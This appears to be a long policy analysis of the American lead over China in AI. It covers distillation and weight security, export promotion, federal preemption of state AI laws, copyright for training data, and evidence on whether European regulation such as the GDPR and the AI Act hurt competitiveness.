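Model weights and hidden reasoning are scarce, so security measures protect something a rival cannot easily buy. Only American companies bear the cost. Stopping all distillation would probably lengthen the American lead by up to three months, while preventing one theft could save about seven months. The gain from blocking distillation would fade as Chinese developers trained better teacher models of their own, but weight security stays useful if companies keep improving it. Companies already have a strong commercial reason to stop distillation, but less reason to pay for protection against spy agencies, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country rather than the company. Government rules or money are therefore more likely to change what companies do about theft than what they do about distillation.

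Adoption measures act on skills, billing rules and habits, which limit the use of AI more than access to models does. They change the lead in use, but they hardly change the lead in models and don't hold China back. The share of Americans using AI, by Microsoft's measure, has recently grown by about half a percentage point a month, so a programme that added two million users, about one point, would equal two months of growth. Rivals can copy a training programme without taking away its benefits. Most software companies would have adopted AI anyway, so public money achieves more in hospitals, schools and government offices.

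**Export promotion** does little for America's lead in the short run. An extra $10 billion a year in foreign sales would leave American companies $6.5 billion after the cost of serving customers, if they kept the 65% that Rhodium Group estimates for Anthropic. Spending that on compute would add 1% to the biggest technology companies' budgets, or about two days of growth. Exporting chips while supply is short also leaves fewer for American data centres.

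Hardware is the lasting part of an export package, since a government that has built a data centre around Nvidia chips will use them for years. Models are much easier to replace, as Z.ai's customers showed when they moved to cheaper hosts within three weeks. Loans could matter in countries that would otherwise buy from Huawei, but Huawei has too few chips even to supply China. Until it has more, American companies would win most of these customers without help.

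## Overriding state AI laws and exempting training data from copyright

Chips, power lines and visas require government money or political effort. Preemption and a copyright exemption for AI training would cost the Treasury almost nothing, because they only remove legal obligations. Preemption is a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. The exemption would let developers train models on copyrighted works without permission. OpenAI asked the White House for help with both in 2025 and justified both by competition with China. Residents would lose the protection of state laws, and authors would lose the chance to charge developers for using their work.

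### From a ten-year ban to a federal minimum

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. In November Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed that bill without it.

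President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force that does nothing except fight state AI laws in court. The order also cut states off from part of a federal broadband programme's money if their AI rules were "onerous". The Justice Department memo that created the task force uses the race argument, citing a policy to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance".

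An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has made this objection to each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed its law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

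Congress has meanwhile moved towards a narrower override. A bipartisan House draft in June, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the draft left alone laws on chatbots and laws that apply to everyone, but could have overridden state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged that its preemption clause made it worse than no bill.

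The draft's two sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November Trahan published a revision that would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. In eighteen months, the main proposal in Congress has shrunk from a ban on enforcing most state AI laws to a minimum that any state may exceed. Democrats take over the House in January, so a return to the ten-year ban is unlikely.

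The administration has done no better in court. Neither the task force nor the Federal Trade Commission's theory had produced a ruling by the end of November. The Justice Department has backed two suits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, one concerning Colorado and the other a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The department filed in support of xAI's free speech challenge to the Minnesota law in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge declined to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Banning these tools does not slow anyone's research, so the case has no bearing on the lead.

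### What the states have enacted

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of AI bills. Thierer told a House subcommittee that more than 1,000 were pending across the country, over 130 of them in New York (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, 2025). Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025.

Far fewer become law. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, use a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, which found that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Many of them regulate nobody outside the state government:

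| Subject of the law | States that passed one in 2024 | Whom it mainly binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | 22 | People who make them |
| AI in political advertising | 17 | Campaigns and advertisers |
| Copies of a person's voice or likeness | 3 | People who make them |
| Bodies to study AI | 16 | State government |
| Money for AI research | 15 | Nobody |
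| Important decisions about individuals | 1 (Colorado) | Developers and users of AI |

Only the Colorado law placed significant duties on the companies that build AI systems. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, mostly about disclosure. Dougherty (2026) reported in July, in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that Illinois legislators modelled theirs on the other two. So the states have so far copied more than contradicted each other on frontier models, which are the main concern of the race argument.

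### The case for one national rule

Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation. He argues that developers sell the same model everywhere, so when one large state sets a strict rule, companies must either follow it nationwide or maintain a separate product. California or New York then ends up setting policy for Texas. AI products also improve as more people use them, so dividing the market does more harm. He says that allowing a patchwork of state laws while competing with China would be "tantamount to shooting ourselves in the foot".

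He has allies among Democrats. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to override his own state's law, and the governors of Connecticut and New York have complained about companies having to follow different rules in each state. Thierer would have Congress take over the regulation of frontier models and of audits for bias, because federal officials have technical expertise and classified information that states lack. States could still use their ordinary laws to punish people who do harm with AI.

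The differences he worries about are real in one area, software that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Both California's and Colorado's rules on such tools start to apply on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compared them:

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with about $28 million in revenue, data on 100,000 people or households, or most of their revenue from selling data | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits |
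| Which tools count | Those that substantially replace a human decision | Those that materially influence one |
| Fields covered | Lending, housing, education, jobs, health care | The same, plus insurance and government services |
| Notice before use | Detailed, with how to opt out | Short, and a public notice is enough |
| After a decision | Right to learn how the tool was used, and an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | After a bad result, an explanation, correction of wrong data and human review |

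Suppose a charity with 15 employees buys software that scores job applicants, and a manager reads the scores before deciding whom to hire. In California the charity has no duties under these rules. In Colorado it probably has to post a notice, explain each rejection and offer a review. A company that sells the software in both states needs two sets of instructions for its customers.

Little is known about how much such differences cost. Colorado's legislative analysts estimated only the new law's cost to the state, which was $56,286, mostly for a part-time lawyer to write the rules (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, 2026). In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, that Colorado had published no figures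 on what companies would pay.

The closest estimate of what a patchwork of state AI laws would cost comes from privacy law. In 2022 the think tank ITIF estimated that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, companies would face $98 billion to $112 billion a year in costs from laws outside their home state, about a fifth of it falling on small businesses. The total includes items such as audits, data requests and less effective advertising. ITIF wants a single federal privacy law, and it assumed that every state would act, which most had not done. The figure also covers the whole economy, so it is a guide to how a patchwork might slow the use of AI but is of little help in judging the effect on the best models.

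Suppose that every state passed a different AI law, and that a frontier developer needed ten full-time staff at $500,000 each to comply with each one. The company would pay $250 million a year, or about 4% of a $6 billion training budget. By the formula that converts costs into time, with compute growing fivefold a year, it would fall about nine days behind. A start-up with 20 employees that had to hire two compliance officers would spend nearly a tenth of its payroll on them. Thierer's argument is therefore stronger for small firms, most of which build applications, than for the contest between the best American and Chinese models.

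State AI laws also bind foreign companies, so a Chinese firm that sells a hiring tool in Colorado has the same duties there as an American one. A fine is harder to collect from a company in China, but many Americans use Chinese models through American companies that host the open weights, and a state can fine those hosts. American developers are at a disadvantage mainly when a law governs how they build a model, because a Chinese developer with no American customers can ignore it.

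### Colorado's law, which never took effect

Critics of state regulation cite Colorado's AI Act of 2024 more than any other law. It covered AI systems that help make "consequential" decisions in fields such as housing, employment, health care and education. Developers would have had to document their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the act also called for assessments of the risk of racial, gender and political bias. Courts normally hold a landlord or employer liable for discrimination after it has happened, but Colorado wanted to regulate the software supplier before anyone had used the product.

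In August 2025, Colorado legislators postponed the act until June 2026. xAI then sued, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department objected to, among other things, an exemption for systems that companies use to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. It says the exemption permits unequal treatment without the justification that the Constitution requires, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. This argument is about equal treatment and doesn't depend on competition with China.

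Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while it wrote the detailed rules, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 27 April a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the act, or any law amending it, until he had finished those rules and the court had ruled in xAI's case. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement that the state senate had passed 34 to 1.

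Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new law, which relies on notices and appeals. Developers must tell their customers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it fails. Organisations that use a system must tell people they are using it, explain a bad result within 30 days, and let people correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Until 2030 the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing. EPIC says it regrets that the legislature removed many safety and testing requirements, and that it has joined two other groups in asking for stricter detailed rules.

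Even the milder law could slow the use of AI in Colorado. Crenshaw objects to a draft rule that presumes the software influenced a decision whenever the reviewer saw its output and reached the same conclusion. The presumption would apply to a loan officer who agreed with the software for her own reasons, unless the bank could prove that she judged independently. Another draft rule would make organisations name every source of the personal data they used, including sources that their suppliers bought from. A cautious bank might decide not to use the software at all. The Chamber has an interest in making the rules sound unworkable, and the state has already softened several of them in response to its comments.

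The national effect is bound to be small because Colorado has under 2% of the American population. Even if everyone there stopped using AI, the share of Americans who use it would fall by about half a percentage point on Microsoft's measure, or about a month's growth. The effect would be larger if other states copied Colorado's law, but Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and Texas scaled back its own before passing it.

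### Trust, and what Congress did about cars and food labels

In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) uses the AI race with China as an argument against preemption. Dorsey is a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, so the dispute does not follow party lines. She argues that China's government can order people to adopt AI, while the American government has to persuade them. She cites surveys in which 81% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its use. When supporters tried to put preemption into the defence bill, 57% of Americans opposed it and 19% were in favour.

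Her premise about trust is sound, but the surveys are weak evidence for her conclusion. People who say laws would make them trust AI more may not use it more once the laws pass, and few would know which state laws apply to them. AI use in the United States has also kept growing without a federal standard. Her argument works best for hospitals, schools and banks, where one scandal can set back a whole sector. She would accept preemption if Congress passed federal standards first.

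Fu and Phillips-Robins, at the Carnegie Endowment, reach a similar position from the history of older technologies. Congress has usually overridden state laws by replacing them with a federal rule, and the Supreme Court does not allow Congress merely to forbid states from legislating. Timing has also mattered. Carmakers fought California's exhaust limits in the early 1960s, and asked for a national standard only when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider limits too. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules but let California apply for a waiver, and the industry adapted to two standards.

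Congress can also act quickly when a single state's law threatens a national industry. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and within a month of the law taking effect, President Obama signed a bill that replaced it with a much weaker federal rule. By then about half the states had similar measures pending. This example undercuts the claim that Congress must override state AI laws in advance.

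In September 2025 the two authors concluded that the feared conflict between state AI laws had not materialised, and that the case for a federal rule was strongest for the development of large models. Events since then partly support this. Colorado retreated, and the three frontier laws resemble each other. But California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions conflict, and companies operating in both states will have to deal with that from January. A federal rule on those decisions might help adoption more than one on frontier models, but Congress has concentrated on frontier models. If Congress does override state laws, the timing will matter. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

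### What copyright law allows in four places

Trump shared OpenAI's view that American developers would lose the AI race if only Chinese ones could train on protected works. In July 2025 he said that a successful AI programme was impossible if developers had to pay for every article and book, and that China was not doing so. His Action Plan, published the same day, proposed no change to copyright law.

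China's written law is stricter than OpenAI or Trump implied:

| | May a company copy protected works to train a model? |
|---|---|
| United States | Sometimes. Judges apply the doctrine of fair use, which weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the harm to the work's market |
| China | The copyright law has no exception for training. Rules on generative AI from 2023 tell providers not to infringe intellectual property |
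| Japan | Usually. Since 2019 the law has allowed copying for data analysis, including by companies, unless it unreasonably harms the owner |
| European Union | Yes, if the company has lawful access and the owner has not opted out. Research organisations can ignore the opt-out |

OpenAI's point makes more sense as an argument about enforcement. In 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had prepared 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library, to train a model that reads images and text. Chinese courts have mostly dealt with what models produce, and they have awarded very little. In an early case, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, over pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. Chinese developers seem unlikely to owe billions to the writers whose books they used.

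But American companies used pirate libraries too, so the difference is what happened afterwards. American copyright law can also apply to Chinese companies that sell in the United States. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese company MiniMax in California over its video generator.

Japan has had one of the world's most permissive copyright rules for AI training since 2019, but every frontier model since 2023 has been American, built while it was unclear whether US law allowed training on copyrighted work. This suggests that an exemption is not enough to make a country competitive. It does not prove that copyright is irrelevant, because Japan also has much less compute and investment than the United States.

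### American rulings and the Anthropic settlement

American trial judges issued three important rulings in 2025. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied case summaries from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to train a search tool. Ross's tool was not generative and competed directly with Thomson Reuters, so the ruling is a poor guide to how courts will treat chatbots. A federal appeals court agreed to hear Ross's appeal.

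In June Judge William Alsup ruled, in a suit by authors against Anthropic, that training on books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, but he did not excuse it for downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a library. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in favour of Meta, but only because the authors had argued it badly. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books. He called it "ridiculous" to think that rulings against the companies would stop the technology, because they would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them as much as they claimed.

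Anthropic settled the claims about pirated copies in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

The settlement was very large for a copyright case but small for the AI industry. The biggest American technology companies will spend as much on computing clusters every 20 hours or so this year. At the price of the first cluster at Colossus 2, it would have bought about 43,000 H100-equivalents, or about half of what Huawei has at Horinger. It was more of a burden for Anthropic in 2025, at more than a tenth of the $13 billion the company had just raised from investors. At its September 2026 revenue, Anthropic would take in the same amount in eight days.

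The risk that led Anthropic to settle was much larger. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. For 480,000 books, that is between $360 million and $72 billion. A jury could have bankrupted one of the leading American developers, and a Chinese court is unlikely to do the same to DeepSeek. This is the best form of the race argument about copyright, but it supports a limit on damages, or a clear rule about which copying is legal, more than a complete exemption.

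Licences are different because a developer can plan for them. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, reportedly agreed in 2024 to let OpenAI use its journalism for about $250 million over five years. At $50 million a year, that is under 1% of a $6 billion training budget. HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 per book for a three-year licence. Licensing 480,000 books at that price would cost $2.4 billion, and licensing seven million would cost $35 billion. Even rich developers would license only some books at those prices. As long as Alsup's reasoning holds, they could instead buy printed copies and scan them for a small fraction of the cost.

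### The five questions for preemption and copyright

Overriding state AI laws would relieve a shortage only where those laws use up something that money cannot easily replace, such as researchers' time. The three frontier laws take up the hours people spend on safety reports, and the rules on automated decisions wear down small firms' willingness to put up with them. Training text is less scarce, since a rival can train on the same book without using it up, and American developers can already use most of the text on the open web.

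| Change | Effect on the United States |
|---|---|
| 50 different state laws, each costing a frontier developer $5 million a year | 9 days behind in models |
| Colorado stops using AI altogether | 1 month of growth in use lost |
| Copyright licences make training 10% more expensive | 22 days behind in models |
| Copyright licences double the cost of training | 5 months behind in models |

As before, the figures for models are upper limits. The last row is a deliberately extreme case that would require an appeals court to reject fair use and sellers to hold out for very high prices. Even then, Congress could respond with a compulsory licence at a fixed price.

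Neither measure would hinder China much. Preemption would help both American companies and Chinese companies that sell in the United States. A copyright exemption would favour American developers somewhat more, because Chinese developers already face little risk at home. But Chinese developers who distil American models would share part of that benefit, by getting some of what those models learned from copyrighted books. The gains could last for decades if Congress wrote the measures into law, but China could match a copyright exemption at any time by passing its own or by continuing not to enforce its copyright rules.

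Colorado rewrote its law before Congress acted, although the lawsuit and the threat of losing federal money may have hurried it. Alsup's ruling already lets developers train on books they have bought, so a copyright exemption would mostly benefit companies that had not bought their copies. The race argument for preemption would be stronger if a large state required its own approval before a developer could train or use a frontier model. Hiring ten staff per state would not solve that problem, because it would not shorten the wait for approval.

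## What Europe's experience shows about regulation and competitiveness

American opponents of AI rules, such as Senator Cruz, often point to Europe as a warning. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* recounts that in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the European Union (EU) it was "late to the race" in AI because its digital rules had held technology back. Europe does trail, since every frontier model since 2023 has been American. But the main duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect. The best evidence comes from older European laws.

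### Three studies that found a cost

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018.

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) estimates the GDPR's effect on venture capital by comparing the change in European deals with the change in American deals over the same period. The comparison assumes that the two regions would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they did before 2016. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, European ventures had 26.1% fewer deals a month than the American trend implied.

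The fall was steepest among the kinds of company that AI start-ups resemble. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) gives 31% for ventures that rely heavily on data, 34% for early-stage deals and 30.3% for companies under three years old. Foreign investors also retreated more than local ones:

| Investor's home | Fall in number of deals | Fall in average size of deal |
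|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22% | 42% |
| Another EU country | 16% | 36% |
| Same country as the venture | 12% | 28% |

Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors could judge more easily how their own regulators would enforce the law. A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It also compares industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little, to separate the law's effect from anything that affected all European start-ups. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries.

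These are good studies, and they show that a broad digital law can drive away investors. They cover only the first year or so of enforcement, when nobody knew how strict regulators would be, and the effect was already weaker in the second six months. They also count deals, which is a poor measure of whether Europe lost any company that would have become important. Some of the money may have gone to American start-ups instead, in which case Europe's absolute loss was less than 26.1%, but the relative figure is the right one for judging competitive position.

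The evidence on phone apps is more disputed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. When the GDPR took effect, over a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so the loss was not limited to unpopular apps. The paper estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

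Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing old apps from its store at the time. In December 2017 it had announced that, for the first time in the store's ten years, it would remove apps that developers had not updated. On a single day in March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, 116,654 apps disappeared. Apple's store lost about 10% of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, compared with 8% before. Europe also provided less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to close a third of the world's apps.

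The reply is strong enough that the one-third figure should not be used as an estimate of the GDPR's effect, even though Apple's store is an imperfect comparison, because the GDPR covers its apps too and its $99 yearly fee had already pushed out neglected ones. Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers is better evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it. The survey missed developers who had given up entirely, so the true effect may be larger.

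The third study is about labour rules rather than data. French companies take on many extra labour obligations once they have 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to test whether companies innovate less when growth would bring them under more rules. It measures innovation by patents, and its sample had more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021). The share of firms that innovated fell sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just below the threshold also increased their patenting less than others did when demand for their products rose.

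Aghion and colleagues calculated that the rules reduced innovation in the whole economy by about 5.4%, with the loss confined to incremental improvements. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they explain that a company gains little by growing from 49 employees to 52 and takes on all the new obligations. It therefore doesn't pursue a small improvement, but it still goes ahead with an idea that could take it to 500 employees.

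This suggests that size thresholds do little harm to frontier AI developers, which hope to grow far beyond any threshold. They may do more harm to ordinary software firms, which make most of the products that spread AI through an economy.

### Bradford's other explanations

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe is weak because it has not reproduced four features of the American system, not because of regulation.

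European start-ups have a harder time raising money than American ones. Europeans keep more of their savings in banks, which rarely lend to start-ups without collateral, and Europe's stock markets and investment funds are split along national lines. American founders can usually clear their debts through bankruptcy and try again, while many European countries long left failed entrepreneurs in debt for years, which discourages risky ventures. The United States has also been better at attracting talented immigrants, although its recent visa policy puts that advantage at risk. An American start-up can sell to more than 300 million people in one language and under mostly common rules, while a Portuguese one faces different tax, employment and company law in each European country it expands into.

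The timing supports her. Google, Amazon and Facebook all became dominant in Europe before the GDPR. DeepMind, probably Europe's most successful AI laboratory, was founded in London in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014, ten years before the AI Act. European digital law also binds American companies that serve Europeans, and those companies still lead there. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* describes EU rules and fines as an obstacle for American companies abroad, the opposite of the complaint that they mainly handicap Europeans. China adopted a strict privacy law in 2021, and its models have stayed within months of the frontier, although its government enforces that law selectively.

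Defenders of the older view can answer that Europe already regulated data before 2018, under a 1995 directive, and that investors react to laws before the laws take effect. INFORMS reports that deals for consumer-facing European companies were already falling after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. The AI Act could have had the same effect from 2024.

Bradford compares two economies that differ in many ways at once, so she can show that other causes are probably larger than regulation, but not that regulation does no harm. Her fourth cause, the incomplete single market, is also partly regulation, because it means 27 sets of national rules, much like the patchwork that Adam Thierer fears from American states. The GDPR was supposed to reduce that problem by replacing national privacy laws with one, but INFORMS lists differences between national enforcers among the likely reasons investors withdrew.

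### What Draghi blamed

*The future of European competitiveness*, a September 2024 report to the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, is the EU's most influential account of its own weakness. People often cite it for its attack on regulation. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He criticised the AI Act for placing extra duties on models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, which some leading models had already exceeded.

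He gave at least as much weight to other causes. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Funds in the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States and 40% in China. Nearly 30% of the start-ups worth over a billion dollars that Europeans founded between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. No European company worth more than €100 billion had been built from scratch in the previous fifty years. He mainly asked for an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year, almost 5% of the EU's output.

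The shortage of capital is clear in AI. In September 2025 Mistral, the leading French developer, raised €1.7 billion, while Anthropic raised $13 billion, over six times as much.

### Can rules make companies more innovative?

Some economists think that regulation can improve competitiveness. Porter and van der Linde, whom Abiri cites, thought that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find savings they had overlooked. They gave the Dutch flower industry as an example. When pollution of soil and groundwater became a serious problem, growers moved their plants from soil to water and rock wool, in greenhouses that recycle the water. This reduced pollution and fertiliser use and produced better flowers.

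The weak version of the Porter hypothesis is that regulation causes some innovation, and the strong version is that this innovation more than pays for the cost of the regulation. Critics object that companies do not usually need a regulator to tell them where they are wasting money.

Abiri also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, but their full findings support his argument less well. They found that environmental rules prompt innovation in clean technology, but that the benefits do not seem large enough to cover the costs to the regulated companies. The short-run harm to trade, jobs and productivity was small and fell mostly on industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. So the evidence supports the weak version of the hypothesis but not the strong one.

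Abiri also writes that environmental standards created Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Tesla earned billions by selling credits to carmakers that could not meet emissions rules, but BYD also had years of Chinese subsidies. Those rules rewarded companies for selling electric cars. An AI safety rule does not give developers a similar product to sell, although it could create customers for companies that test and insure AI systems. The strong version is most plausible for hospitals and banks, which may not know how often their software makes mistakes until a rule makes them check.

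### What the EU changed in the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. It places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit, and AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, document the system, design it so that a person can oversee it, and pass an assessment before sale. Separate duties cover general-purpose models, including frontier models.

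In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the act in the name of competitiveness. The changes became law in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start:

| Duty | Before | After | Commission's estimate of the yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | From August 2026 | From December 2027 | €68 to €204 million, with the next row |
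| High-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2027 | From August 2028 | |
| Training staff to understand AI | Ensure a sufficient level | Support staff in learning, with no required level | €223 million, if the duty on companies had gone |
| Registering systems that escape the high-risk label | Full entry in a public database | Shorter entry | €0.15 million, if the duty had gone |
| Simplified quality management | For firms with under 10 staff | For firms with under 250 | None |
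| Lighter paperwork for smaller firms | Under 250 staff | Under 750 | €2.5 million |

The amendment also moved machinery from the act's main high-risk rules to machinery law and narrowed the definition of a safety component. It added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Nearly all the relief therefore went to companies that build or use applications.

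The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the proposal would save a total of €297 million to €433 million a year. The largest American technology companies spend that much on computing clusters in less than seven hours. The estimate is too high for the final law, because more than half of the savings came from dropping a training duty that the law kept in a weaker form. Those savings also rest on little more than an assumption that each of about 223,000 companies would have spent €1,000 on training it would not otherwise have done.

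The estimate of the savings from the delay may be too low. The high-risk duties were expected to cost €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for checks, once official technical standards set out how to comply. The standards were late, so the Commission asked companies that had volunteered to follow the act early how much more compliance would cost without the standards, and used an average increase of 34%. That average appears to count the 40% of companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Excluding them would raise the average to about 57% and the savings to between €113 million and €340 million a year. The percentages would fit a survey with as few as 15 responses, so neither average is very reliable.

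Averages also hide the cost to small suppliers. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimated for the Commission in 2021 that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A medical device maker already has such a system, but a ten-person start-up that sells hiring software usually does not. The simpler version for smaller firms may therefore matter more than anything else in the amendment. The Commission did not estimate its monetary effect and expected only about 7,000 more companies to qualify. The threshold for lighter paperwork has risen from 250 employees to 750, so a company can grow for longer before the full rules apply, but Aghion and colleagues' findings suggest that some will still hesitate to grow past it.

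Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry called Europe's wider programme of deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups said it went too far. Raposo (2026), who considers the AI Act excessive, calls the changes to it "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, warned before the vote that looser rules could entrench the foreign companies that already dominate European markets. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presented the changes as a way to help with compliance while keeping the act's main provisions.

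Raposo's complaint is fair in substance, because most of the high-risk duties remain and companies still have to prepare for them. If investors dislike uncertainty, the delay also does harm by prolonging it by up to 16 months. But starting the duties on time without standards would have been worse for companies, because they would have had to guess what counted as compliance.

### How much regulation explains, and who bears it

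The formula that converts money into time gives a rough comparison of the causes, assuming that investment is spent on compute and that frontier compute grows fivefold a year. For electricity, suppose power costs $80 per megawatt-hour in the United States and $200 in Europe, and a data centre costs $38 million per megawatt and runs for five years.

| Difference between Europe and the United States | Europe falls behind by |
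|---|---|
| A tenth as much venture capital | 17 months |
| Foreign investors' money after the GDPR, down 55% | 6 months |
| Number of deals after the GDPR, down 26% | 2 months |
| Electricity at two and a half times the price | 1 month |
| Research 5.4% slower, as under the French rules | 20 days more each year |

The 55% combines the fall in the number of foreign deals with the fall in their size. The gap in venture capital already includes any effect of the GDPR, so a similar law might explain two to six of the 17 months. Six months is probably too high because local investors withdrew less, and all the figures exaggerate the effect on models. By these estimates, regulation contributes to Europe's weakness in AI, but the shortage of capital would still be large without it.

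Most of that cost falls on young companies that build applications, especially those that handle personal data and need money from abroad. It reaches them mainly before they have a product, when investors who cannot predict how a regulator will behave put their money elsewhere. Established companies can spread legal costs over millions of customers. Training a frontier model in France or Germany does not trigger the AI Act's high-risk duties, so postponing those duties does almost nothing for Mistral's position against OpenAI, though it may help European firms adopt AI. The figures officials used put adoption at 13.5% of companies with at least ten employees and 41% of large ones.

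An American law as broad as the GDPR would probably do less damage, because American start-ups depend less on foreign investors. Jia and colleagues also point out that a country that invests heavily abroad can gain when others regulate, since more of its capital stays at home. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government attracts investment by keeping its rules lax even if every country would be better off with strict ones. This supports part of the race argument, at least for start-ups, and also gives governments a reason to agree on common rules.

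## Safety rules for frontier models

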